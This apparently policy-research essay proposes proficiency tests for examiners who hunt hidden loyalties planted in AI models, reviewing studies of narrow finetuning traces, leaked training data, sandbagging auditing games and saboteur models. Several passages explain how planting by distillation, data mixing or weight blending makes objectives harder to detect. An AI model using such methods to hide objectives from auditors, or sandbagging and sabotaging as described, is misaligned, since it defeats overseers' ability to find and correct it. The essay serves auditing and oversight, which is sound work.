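When a laboratory adds thiodiglycol to an OPCW test sample, the molecules are identical to those that mustard gas leaves behind in water, so a chemist who can identify one can identify the other, even if the surrounding soil differs. An organiser who plants an objective in a model can't be sure that it resembles one that arose on its own. Two models might both write drafts that go easy on State B. One might do so because of a few hours of extra training on that subject, and the other because of slanted news in its original training text. An examiner of internals studies what training left inside the model, which could differ even if the drafts were identical.

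Builders of test models usually take a finished public model and train it further on a small set of texts about one behaviour, which is called narrow finetuning. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) lists ways in which this departs from the broad training that developers do. Narrow training does nothing to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, so it can change in odd ways. It can also make the trained subject too prominent in the model's activations when a prompt is about something else. Slocum ran into this problem when he taught models false facts as practice material for auditors. The models brought up the facts in largely unrelated conversations, which made the exercise too easy.

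### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how prominent a planted subject can be. They ran an original model and its retrained copy on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position *j* they then calculated

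*δ*(*j*) = average over all texts of [*h*(*j*) in the retrained copy − *h*(*j*) in the original],

where *h*(*j*) is the row of activations at that position. If the extra training had affected the model only when the planted subject came up, this average should contain little information about the subject. In fact it contained a lot. The researchers inserted it into a fixed prompt and looked at which words the model predicted next, and they also added it to the model's activations while the model answered 20 ordinary requests. One model had learned a fondness for cats from nothing but sequences of numbers. When they steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

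The researchers gave these results to an AI investigator and tested it on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the models had been trained to treat false facts as true, six to give harmful advice, six to hint at a secret word, and one to express a love of cats. With the results and five prompts to try on them, the investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without any prompts, it identified the subject for 82%. The best investigator that could only converse with the models did so for 39%, using 50 prompts.

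This is a much larger advantage for reading internals than AuditBench found, but it is weak evidence of how an examiner would do on State B's model. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or no trace. They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can predict the texts slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their training texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

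The method also requires the original model. State B's company might supply a version from before the model's chat training. Minder and colleagues tried this kind of comparison with models that believed false facts, and the investigator did about as well as before, because the signal from the planted subject was stronger than the signal from everything chat training had changed. A loyalty that State B's company trained into its model along with a thousand other things would probably not stand out as much.

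### Leaks and contradictions

People can discover the hidden behaviour of some test models without any tools, just by reading their outputs. AuditBench's builders trained some of their models on invented documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that one of these models, prompted with "Imagine a world", began discussing PRISM-4. In 18,584 completions from one group of the models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional system or its fictional maker. The researchers checked 300 of these leaks and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt. About half of those unrelated leaks also described the model's hidden behaviour as established fact. On these figures, around 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour in a leak unrelated to the prompt.

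Commenters on the post disagreed about how serious this is. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had hardly used the group of models with the worst problems, and had based its main results on another group. Another commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were more prominent than they should be in a hard test for auditors. A third described exploiting the leaks by generating many completions and selecting those to which the test model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. According to that commenter's team, which had not yet published the result, an auditor with this tool found the behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases on average, more than with any other tool so far. An examiner who passed a treaty body's test this way would have shown only that the organiser's training texts had leaked.

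Test models can also lack the stable character that words like "objective" and "loyalty" imply. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each, and a judging model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Commercial models averaged 1.06 positions per question, while the worst of the narrowly trained models averaged more than twice that. When asked to describe itself, a model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts. Earlier researchers had reported that another model adopted the persona of Adolf Hitler, but it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

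That last example should worry a treaty organisation. A model that brings up State B regardless of the subject is fixated on State B but not loyal to it, just as the other model did not believe it was Hitler. If the organiser's answer key listed the model as loyal, an examiner who correctly reported only a fixation would be marked wrong.

### Same behaviour, different training

If readable traces depend on how the organiser trained a model, examiners' scores will too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting the same harmless behaviours in seven ways. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. Some models learned from demonstrations, some from invented documents, and some from preference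 training, which shows a model two answers and makes the better one more likely. The researchers used each of these three approaches with and without unrelated data, which made six methods. For the seventh, they repeated a stage of the developer's own preference training, whose data are public, and altered some of the data so that the model picked up the behaviour while still learning to be an assistant.

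They adjusted the training until the versions of each model showed the behaviour about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points, because a model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that mentions them occasionally, regardless of how it learned to do so. This produced 61 models. They made 96 more by distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers, and always used different base models for the teacher and the student. An investigator then tried to name the behaviour by using an activation oracle on prompts unrelated to it.

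| How the model got the behaviour | How often the investigator named it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of the developer's own preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
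| Distilled from a model with the behaviour built into the developer's training | 4.8% |

An examiner using this oracle could therefore look fairly competent or almost useless, depending on which of these models the organiser picked. No simple rule predicted which models would be hard, because the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the tool. However, building the behaviour into the developer's training usually made it hard to find. Rewriting the training data for the submarine models also made them harder to read, even with the method and the strength of the behaviour held fixed. Chance during training seems to explain little of this variation, because models trained on the same baking data in a different order gave similar results.

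The models Szablewski and colleagues studied had only about one billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model, and the researchers altered only one late stage of training. They expect behaviours planted earlier to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

### What counts as a good test model

An OPCW laboratory that prepares samples can check that the right chemical is in the soil at the right concentration. Wang and colleagues propose checks for test models that go beyond whether the model shows the behaviour. They compare each test model with the original it came from:

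- It should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. A medical model with a planted bias about young patients should treat older ones normally.
- It should keep the original's general knowledge, its competence in its own field and its ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and its activations should look like the original's on ordinary prompts.

To score the reasoning, a judging model sees some solutions to maths problems from both models and then has to say which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right in a share *d* of cases, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. The score is a perfect 1 if the judge can only guess, and 0 if it is always right. The measure for activations uses the subtraction method that Minder and colleagues developed and counts how many of the words it brings up relate to the planted subject.

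Published test models did poorly on some of these checks. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow hidden decision rules without learning to explain them. These models reached 47% of the original model's score for natural reasoning and 86% for conversation. When asked to explain a decision, one gave no reason because it had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". Conversation may therefore have looked less useful in that experiment than it would be on an undamaged model. Preference training restored much of what the 80 models had lost.

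Unrealistic models can be too easy to read, but damage can also make a model harder to read, so a treaty body could not correct for the lack of realism just by demanding higher scores. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, Wang and colleagues found that a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Their own medical models gave mixed results. Those with a planted racial bias were easier to read when they had kept more medical competence, while those with a gender bias were harder to read when they had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them. Even so, an organiser who measured none of this would not know whether a model was too easy or too hard to read.

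The clean models need extra training too, or an examiner could get a perfect score just by detecting which models had received it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* handles this well by pairing each planted model with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. A treaty body should also include clean models with an innocent slant toward State B.

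### Ways to make the test more realistic

The easiest remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data, but the evidence on it conflicts. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding one part of ordinary text to ten parts of planted material greatly weakened the trace, and at equal parts no investigator averaged above 2 on a five-point scale. Mixing also left the false facts less firmly planted in one small model, which may explain some of the improvement. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant and compared eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on an equal part of unrelated data and the other on none. The oracle did substantially worse on the mixed model in two pairs, better in two, and about the same in four.

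Mixing affects other qualities too. Graham and colleagues tested models with a planted left-wing or right-wing slant on economics, which is fairly close to State A's complaint. Adding innocuous data made these models as consistent as the original, though in only a few trials. In the medical models, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the chat data, such as its bulleted lists. Those models had almost no trace in their activations before mixing, so there was little to fix. An organiser should probably check for a trace first and mix in other data only if there is one.

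Wang and colleagues prefer to blend the finished test model with its original. The blended model has weights (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁, where *W*₀ is the original weights, *W*₁ is the retrained weights, and *q* is between 0 and 1. In a model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as without blending, but too weak to use at 0.6 or below. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning both recovered as *q* fell. The method takes almost no extra computation, since the organiser can try many values of *q* without training again. But the scores are only proxies for realism, and tuning models to them could produce models that score well but are still unrealistic in ways nobody has measured.

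Building the objective into a developer's full training is the most realistic option, but it would require the developer's data, computers and consent. Distillation costs much less and produces models that are about as hard to read. But a model can be hard to read without being realistic, and nobody has shown that a distilled preference for Italian food resembles one that a model developed on its own. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between how reliably a test model shows a behaviour and how plausibly ordinary training could have produced it.

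Instead of planting objectives, an organiser could use failures that arose naturally, such as the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when a prompt mentioned Tibet. But examiners would recognise a famous case, and the answer key would be incomplete, because outsiders can confirm what the model does without knowing why. Developers presumably have unpublished failures that they have traced to particular training data, and even a few of those would be very valuable for checking the test itself. If examiners who did well on planted objectives also did well on the natural failures, the treaty body would have some evidence that tests with planted objectives measure the right skill.

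Until then, the most practical course is to vary the planting methods within each test, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend for research. An examiner who relies on one kind of trace will then fail on the models that lack it, although varying the methods doesn't make any single model more realistic. The organiser should also report results separately for each method, since an average could hide a complete failure on the distilled models.

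### Would a state's loyalty look like a test model?

The treaty in the running case bans loyalties that somebody deliberately trained into a model. A test organiser does much the same thing with similar techniques, so in this respect the test is closer to a breach than to an unintended slant. Some real training is also narrow. Cloud and Slocum point out that OpenAI lets customers train its models on their own narrow data and deploy the results. If an insider at State B's company had hurriedly added the loyalty just before release, the model might well carry the sort of trace Minder and colleagues found.

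A government that controlled the developer would have more choice in how to plant the loyalty. It could spread the loyalty through ordinary training, and unlike a researcher building a test model, it would have a motive to hide it. It could also examine its own model with the published tools before anyone else did. The test therefore resembles a clumsy breach more closely than a careful one, though a treaty body would most need help finding careful breaches.

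The difference would matter less if models stored similar objectives in similar ways however they acquired them. Some evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different bad datasets converge on the same direction in their activations, and that researchers can use this direction to alter the misbehaviour. An examiner who learned to find the direction in one model could look for it in another.

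Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained models back and forth between good and bad behaviour and found that internal signatures from earlier work did not consistently track how the models behaved. Both papers used narrow training throughout, so even complete agreement between them would not show that naturally acquired objectives resemble planted ones. A loyalty to State B is also much more specific than a general tendency to misbehave, so two models might share a direction for "harmful" but have nothing in common in how they favour a particular country.

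### What a pass would be worth

An imperfect test can still keep out some bad examiners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 applicants could find a real loyalty. The test models carry obvious traces of their planted loyalties, so 95% of the capable applicants pass, and so do 70% of the others. Then 38 capable applicants and 42 incapable ones pass. Only 48% of those who pass are capable, which is hardly better than the 40% the treaty body would get by accepting everyone. But 18 of the 20 who fail are incapable, so the treaty body would be right to turn them away.

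With more realistic models, perhaps 80% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others would pass. Then 32 of the 44 who passed, or 73%, could do the real work, but the treaty body would reject eight capable applicants instead of two.

The argument for screening assumes that people who can do the real work will also pass the test. That is plausible when the test models are merely too easy. It is less plausible when the test models are damaged, because an examiner who would do well on State B's intact commercial model might struggle with one that contradicts itself or can't explain its answers. With repeated tests, laboratories could also learn to subtract the original model and look for leaked training text, and hire people who are good at that. Their grades would then improve every year without their getting better at finding a carefully hidden loyalty.

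For this reason, a pass should apply only to the conditions of the test: which planting methods the organiser used, how large the models were, and whether examiners had the original for comparison. The OPCW limits its designations in a similar way. An examiner who has found loyalties only by comparing a model with its original is not qualified for a dispute in which State B's company has no earlier version to hand over.

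These limits matter most when an examiner finds nothing in State B's model, because the treaty body then has to rely on that examiner's miss rate. An examiner who missed one in ten planted objectives might miss half of the loyalties that a capable government had carefully hidden, and scores on easier models would not show this.

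## How many test models are needed, and how should errors be scored?

An examiner's miss rate is hard to estimate from a handful of models, however realistic they are. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two auditing games. In each, one team prepared two models that were sandbagging, or hiding abilities, and three clean ones, and another team had to say which were sandbagging. In a trial game, the searching team accused none of the clean models. In the harder final game, it began by accusing all three, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. A treaty body that had seen only one of these games could have badly misjudged how often such a team makes false accusations. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team are too few to estimate error rates.

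### The chance of passing

To be designated, an OPCW laboratory can miss at most one chemical in three tests. With seven chemicals per test, it has to find at least 20 out of 21. Suppose a treaty body asked the same of AI examiners, with planted objectives in place of chemicals, and an examiner finds each objective with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 21 is *p*²¹. The chance of missing exactly one is 21*p*²⁰(1 − *p*), because any of the 21 could be the one missed. The chance of passing is the sum of the two. For *p* = 0.95, this is 0.34 + 0.38 = 0.72.

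| Chance of finding each objective | Passes if at most 1 miss in 21 | Passes if at most 4 misses in 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 72% | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 95% |
| 0.80 | 6% | 59% |
| 0.58 | 0.02% | 2% |

The OPCW's standard would reject more than a quarter of examiners who find 95% of planted objectives and admit about a third of those who find 90%. An examiner who finds 90% would have a 60% chance of qualifying at least once in two separate sets of three tests. Allowing up to four misses may suit a young field better, because it would admit nearly everyone who finds 90% and hardly anyone who finds 58%. However, it would also admit most examiners who find only 80%.

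The figure of 0.58 is only illustrative. It is the average success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. Based on the results Sheshadri and colleagues report, that tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. An examiner with these rates would meet the OPCW's standard 14% of the time if all the test models were of the first kind, and practically never if they were all of the second. The AI investigator also had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens, and a human team with several weeks would work quite differently.

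Real misses are also rarely independent. In the OPCW's 56th test, for example, most laboratories missed the same compound. Suppose each round of an AI test included seven planted models, one of them distilled, and an examiner's tools never worked on distilled models. Over three rounds, the examiner would find 18 of 21 objectives and always fail the OPCW's standard. Another examiner with the same 86% average detection rate but independent misses would pass 18% of the time. If the organiser left out distilled models, the first examiner might pass every time but would still miss any loyalty planted by distillation in a model outside the test.

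Rounds also differ in difficulty. In results published in April 2024, 18 of the 29 grades were As (OPCW, 2024), compared with seven of 16 in results published the previous September (OPCW, 2023). Differences in which laboratories took part may explain some of this gap, but a candidate's chances probably depend on which rounds it enters. An organiser of AI tests could reduce this problem by running an automated investigator on every test model beforehand, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and giving each round a similar mix of easy and hard models.

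### How many clean models?

If an examiner accuses a share *e* of clean models, the chance that it accuses none of *n* clean models is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, again assuming independence. When it accuses none, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value of *e* at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher error rate is possible, but it would produce a result with no false accusations less than one time in 20.

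| Clean models examined, none accused | 95% upper bound on the rate of false accusations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One small test therefore cannot establish a low error rate, even if the examiner makes no mistakes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two clean ones. But an examiner who falsely accused three quarters of clean models would still have a 6% chance of clearing both, and one who detected only 37% of saboteurs would have a 5% chance of finding all three. These saboteurs were also easier to catch than a model with a secret loyalty would be, because nobody had trained them to conceal what they were doing.

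A bound also applies only to clean models like the ones in the test. In Taylor and colleagues' trial game, the clean models were ordinary public models. In the final game, the other team had trained odd but harmless habits into two of the three clean models, such as overusing double negatives or switching between languages. The third was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing. The searching team expected a model of that size to perform better and found its failures suspicious. A perfect record on ordinary models would not have predicted this suspicion.

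An examiner who wrongly accuses only 1% of clean models on average has a 45% chance of accusing at least one of 59, so a treaty body that allowed no errors would reject almost half of examiners this good. It could instead allow one error in 93 models, which gives the same 5% bound. But each extra model takes time. Taylor and colleagues' team had 240 person-hours for the five models in the final game, or 48 per model. At that rate, 59 clean models would take 2,832 person-hours and 299 would take 14,352, about eight years of work for one person.

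Automated examiners are much cheaper to test, so a laboratory that used one for a first screening could run it on 299 clean models. The resulting bound would apply to the screening but not to the judgement of the people who read its output.

### Pooling results

A treaty body could add up results over several years instead. With five clean models in each round and two rounds a year, a laboratory would reach 59 in six years. By then, its staff, its tools and the models it examined would probably have changed. The bound would describe its average performance over those six years, and its current performance might be much better or worse.

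Pooling across laboratories is faster, since 12 laboratories with five clean models each make 60 examinations in a single round. If none of them accused a clean model, the upper bound on their average error rate would be about 5%. But one laboratory could still have a much higher error rate. A laboratory that accuses 20% of clean models has a 33% chance of clearing all five, and the average would not matter to State B if that laboratory examined its model. If all 12 laboratories received the same five models, the pooled result would also be weak evidence about other clean models, however many laboratories took part.

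Pooling results is more useful for separating hard models from weak examiners. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) estimates how much of the variation in forensic examiners' results comes from the items and how much from the examiners, using a statistical model that accounts for who examined what. A treaty body could do the same if its laboratories examined some of the same test models. The body should also require every laboratory to take part. Studies of firearms examiners have consistently found low error rates, but critics point out that the participants volunteered, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026).

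### What each scoring rule encourages

The OPCW automatically fails a laboratory that reports a false positive, and in results published in April 2022, three of the 21 grades were Fs for this reason (OPCW, 2022). But the rule encourages an unsure examiner to report nothing. It also becomes harsher as the organiser adds clean models, because each one is another chance to fail.

A points system can set the balance more precisely. Suppose an examiner gains 1 point for finding a planted objective, loses 1 for missing one, and loses *c* for a false accusation. If the examiner thinks a model has a planted objective with probability *q*, accusing the model earns *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) points on average, and not accusing it earns −*q*. Accusing therefore scores better when *q* is above *c*/(*c* + 2). With a penalty of 1 point, the examiner should accuse whenever it is more than one-third sure, which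 would be reckless in a treaty dispute. If a treaty body wanted examiners to accuse only when they were at least 90% sure, it would have to set the penalty at 18 points.

Examiners could also state the probability that each model is planted, and the organiser would grade these probabilities with a Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where a planted model counts as 1 and a clean one as 0. Lower scores are better. The first phase of Taylor and colleagues' final game is an example.

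| Model | Truth | Stated probability of sandbagging | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | clean | 92% | 0.92² = 0.85 |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 0.75² = 0.56 |
| Maple | clean | 91% | 0.91² = 0.83 |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 0.07² = 0.00 |
| Yew | clean | 95% | 0.95² = 0.90 |

The team's average score was 0.63, where lower is better. This was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time without examining the models. Its score improved to 0.45 in the second phase, when it could train the models and see whether their performance jumped. In the trial game, the score was 0.08.

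The team probably exaggerated these probabilities, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every clean model at most 50%. A team that was 70% sure a model was sandbagging would lose by saying so, whether or not it was right. The Brier score, where lower is better, removes this incentive. If the team is 70% sure, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25. But a pass mark brings some of the incentive back, because an examiner who expects to fall just short may improve their chance of passing by exaggerating. The Brier score also treats a false accusation and a miss as equally bad. It would probably work best as a published measure alongside a separate rule for accusations.

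In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two similar models, one of them with hidden harmful behaviour, and the other team had to identify the compromised one. This format can detect some skill with few models, since someone guessing would get all seven of seven pairs right less than 1% of the time. But it cannot measure how often an examiner would wrongly flag a clean model, because the examiner knows that one model in each pair is compromised.

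### Ten guesses and one accusation

An investigator that used all ten guesses AuditBench allowed would fail under the OPCW's rule even if one guess was perfect, because the other nine would be false positives. On a clean model, all ten would be false positives, but AuditBench had no clean models. The investigator was told that a planted behaviour was certainly there and that it should keep low-confidence candidates.

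This is reasonable for comparing tools but would be a poor way to test examiners. Someone who had memorised the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without examining the model, which is better than the best tool in the study. A treaty body could let examiners list any number of leads for other inspectors to follow up, but it should allow only one formal finding per model and grade only that.

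### Partly right answers

The OPCW gives laboratories full credit for reporting a breakdown product if the original chemical is no longer in the sample. It grades them on what the sample contains when they receive it, and an organiser of AI tests should do the same with models. Suppose the organiser trained a model to favour State B on border questions, and the model came to favour State B on everything. An examiner who reported the broader loyalty would be right, even though the training plan covered only border questions. The organiser therefore has to test each model thoroughly before writing the answer key.

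The key could award separate points for the beneficiary, what the model does for it, and when. "Loyal to State B on all subjects" would earn partial credit if the loyalty covered only border questions. "Loyal to State C" should count as a false accusation even though the model has a planted loyalty, because in a real case the examiner would be accusing the wrong government. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they did not remove quirks their models had before the planting. If an examiner reports a quirk that the original model shares, the organiser should give no credit but should not fail the examiner, much as the OPCW treats impurities.

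Somebody still has to decide whether a written finding matches the key. AuditBench's AI grader saw the true behaviour next to the guesses, and a grader who knows the answer can easily read it into a loose description. It would be safer to give two graders the finding and ten possible objectives without telling them which is correct. Each would then choose the objective that the finding describes, or "none". The wrong options should include close alternatives, such as a loyalty to State C or an innocent slant toward State B. "The model favours a foreign government" would fit several options, so the graders should choose "none". If a finding contained no information and the graders guessed independently, both would pick the right option at most 1% of the time.

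The organiser could measure the graders' error rate by secretly including findings it wrote itself, some of them wrong. It should also expect to change the rules. The OPCW (1998) revised its written procedure after the evaluators of its third test recommended changes.

### When an examiner answers "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and they may answer "inconclusive". According to Dorfman and Valliant's *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (2022), published error rates for these examiners are typically below 1%, but critics argue that the rates do not properly account for inconclusive answers. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes three ways studies have handled these answers: leaving them out, treating them as correct, or treating them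 as errors.

The way an organiser scores inconclusive answers can greatly change the error rate. Suppose an examiner looks at 100 clean models, clears 60, accuses two and calls 38 inconclusive. The error rate is 3% (2 out of 62) if the organiser leaves out the inconclusive answers, 2% if they count as correct, and 40% if they count as errors. *A Variance Decomposition Approach* found that published error rates in the forensic studies were much smaller than failure rates that included inconclusives, and that the size of the gap depended heavily on the study.

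"Inconclusive" is the right answer when the evidence is too poor, and penalizing it would push examiners to guess. But an examiner who can use it freely never has to risk a mistake on a hard case. *A Variance Decomposition Approach* offers a partial solution, which is to compare responses across examiners. If nearly every examiner finds the same item inconclusive, the item is probably the reason, but if only a few do, the reason is probably something about those examiners.

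Inconclusive answers can also favour one side. Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* reports that examiners are more likely to call a comparison inconclusive when the cartridge cases do not match than when they do. Gary Wells, one of the researchers, called this "a terrible injustice to innocent people", who need a report clearing their gun. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* found the same tendency in some regions but not others. It also found large differences between regions with different norms for training and reporting, which suggests that a treaty body could change its examiners' habits by changing its rules.

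State B would be in the same position as the innocent gun owner. If the examiner in the example also called 10 out of 100 loyal models inconclusive, an inconclusive report would multiply the odds that the model has a loyalty by 0.10/0.38, or about 0.26. This would be fairly good evidence in State B's favor, although State A would probably present it as a failure to clear the model. A treaty body should therefore publish how often each examiner answers "inconclusive" on planted models and on clean ones, rather than fold these answers into a single error rate.

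### One test round

The following specification is a proposal for a first round, with numbers that a treaty body could adjust.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Models | 12 under code names, on average seven planted and five clean; the organiser varies the split and does not announce it |
| Planted models | At least three planting methods, including distillation |
| Clean models | Extra training like that of the planted models; some with odd habits, and at least one with an innocent slant toward a country |
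| Checks beforehand | 16 automated investigations of each model, to balance difficulty between rounds |
| Time | 20 working days for a team of four, or 640 person-hours |
| Answers | For each model, a probability and one verdict: a formal finding, "no finding" or "inconclusive" (at most twice per round) |
| Marking | Two graders choose from ten descriptions, and a third decides if they disagree |
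| Result | A false formal finding fails the round; "inconclusive" on a planted model counts as a miss |
| To qualify | Three rounds in a row with no false finding and at most four misses in total |

The 640-hour allowance is based on the 48 person-hours per model in Taylor and colleagues' final game. Twelve models would take 576 hours, which leaves 64 for writing the report. Forty-eight hours per model may be too little, because that team ran out of time before it could try its best method on one of the models, or on the task on which another model was sandbagging. The trial game allowed only eight hours per model, and the team missed one of the two sandbagging models.

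Suppose each round has seven models with planted objectives and five clean models. Assuming independence and no confusion about beneficiaries, an examiner who finds 90% of planted objectives and accuses 1% of clean models would qualify 82% of the time. If the same examiner accused 5% of clean models, the chance of qualifying would fall to 44%. An examiner who finds 58% of planted objectives would qualify about 2% of the time, even with a false accusation rate of 1%.

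Qualifying would still be weak evidence of a low rate of false accusations, since 15 clean models without an error give an upper bound of 18%. The example of two laboratories that examined 2,000 suspected models assumed a rate of 10%. To show that it does at least that well, a laboratory would have to examine 29 clean models without an error, which would take six rounds. With 20 laboratories, each round would take 12,800 person-hours, or about seven years of work for one person, not counting the time needed to build the models and mark the reports.

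## Who could run the tests, and would rival governments accept the results?

To test examiners, a treaty body would need an organiser that could build a dozen models in secret, give laboratories in rival countries access to them, and mark the laboratories' reports. Several governments already evaluate AI models together or regulate the people who audit them, so the treaty body might be able to build on their work.

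### What exists in 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing AI has to an international laboratory network. It brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members later renamed it and made Britain the coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

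The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises. In the first, held in November 2024, members tested a model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The network reported lessons about method and process rather than the output of the tests. The second exercise measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in that exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

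These exercises helped the institutes align their methods, but they were not designed to test how well each one finds hidden objectives. If every member had missed the same secret loyalty, comparing their methods would not have revealed it. Participation has also been uneven, even among allies. The Australian account of the second exercise and UK AISI's account of the third each list nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States.

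In 2026 the network completed its first guide for third-party evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping logs. Examiners of model internals could use some of this advice, but following it would not show that they are skilled.

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the companies' policies and procedures for governing their AI work. An accreditation body can use the standard to decide whether a certifier is competent to judge those procedures, which is a different skill from reading a model's activations.

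The US state of Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires the leading AI companies to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. The auditors check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the law has detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones), so an auditor could demonstrate competence by showing whom it had hired.

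California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first sets up a public registry by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must submit a description of their services, any accreditations they hold, and a standard operating procedure. The people on each audit must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the law does not require a test of those skills. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement.

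The second California law is closer to designation. It directs a state agency to recognise "independent verification organizations" that have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications, benchmarks and methods, and the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers don't have to use these organisations. Before the bill became law, BSA, a software trade group, objected that it set few objective minimum qualifications.

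Neither these laws nor the network's published exercises require auditors to examine a model whose hidden objective the organiser already knows. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) complained more broadly that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, so it had a motive to overstate the problem. But if it is even partly right, a law that requires competence without a way to measure it will end up relying on auditors' CVs.

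California could probably add a proficiency test without passing another law. The agency has yet to write its criteria for verification organisations, and it may adopt further competence standards for registered auditors. Those auditors must explain the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy, and blinded test results would be a good basis. State B would have no reason to accept California's list of examiners, but a treaty body could learn from the scheme and recruit from it.

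### Who should make the test models?

A central secretariat could employ a small team to build every test model. The team would learn which models examiners find hard and could keep the test rounds comparable. But governments would argue over the team members' nationalities, and one careless or bribed employee could reveal a whole year's answers.

Laboratories could instead take turns building and marking the tests, as they do for the OPCW. Each builder would then know the answers to only one round, and no government would control the tests permanently. But a new body for AI might have only a handful of laboratories, so excluding the two that built and marked each round would leave few to be tested.

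Taking turns also gives each state a chance to bias a test. State B's builders could plant objectives by a method their own examiners had practised on, or tell those examiners the answers. They could also give the clean models odd behaviours that tend to register as planted objectives in a rival's tools.

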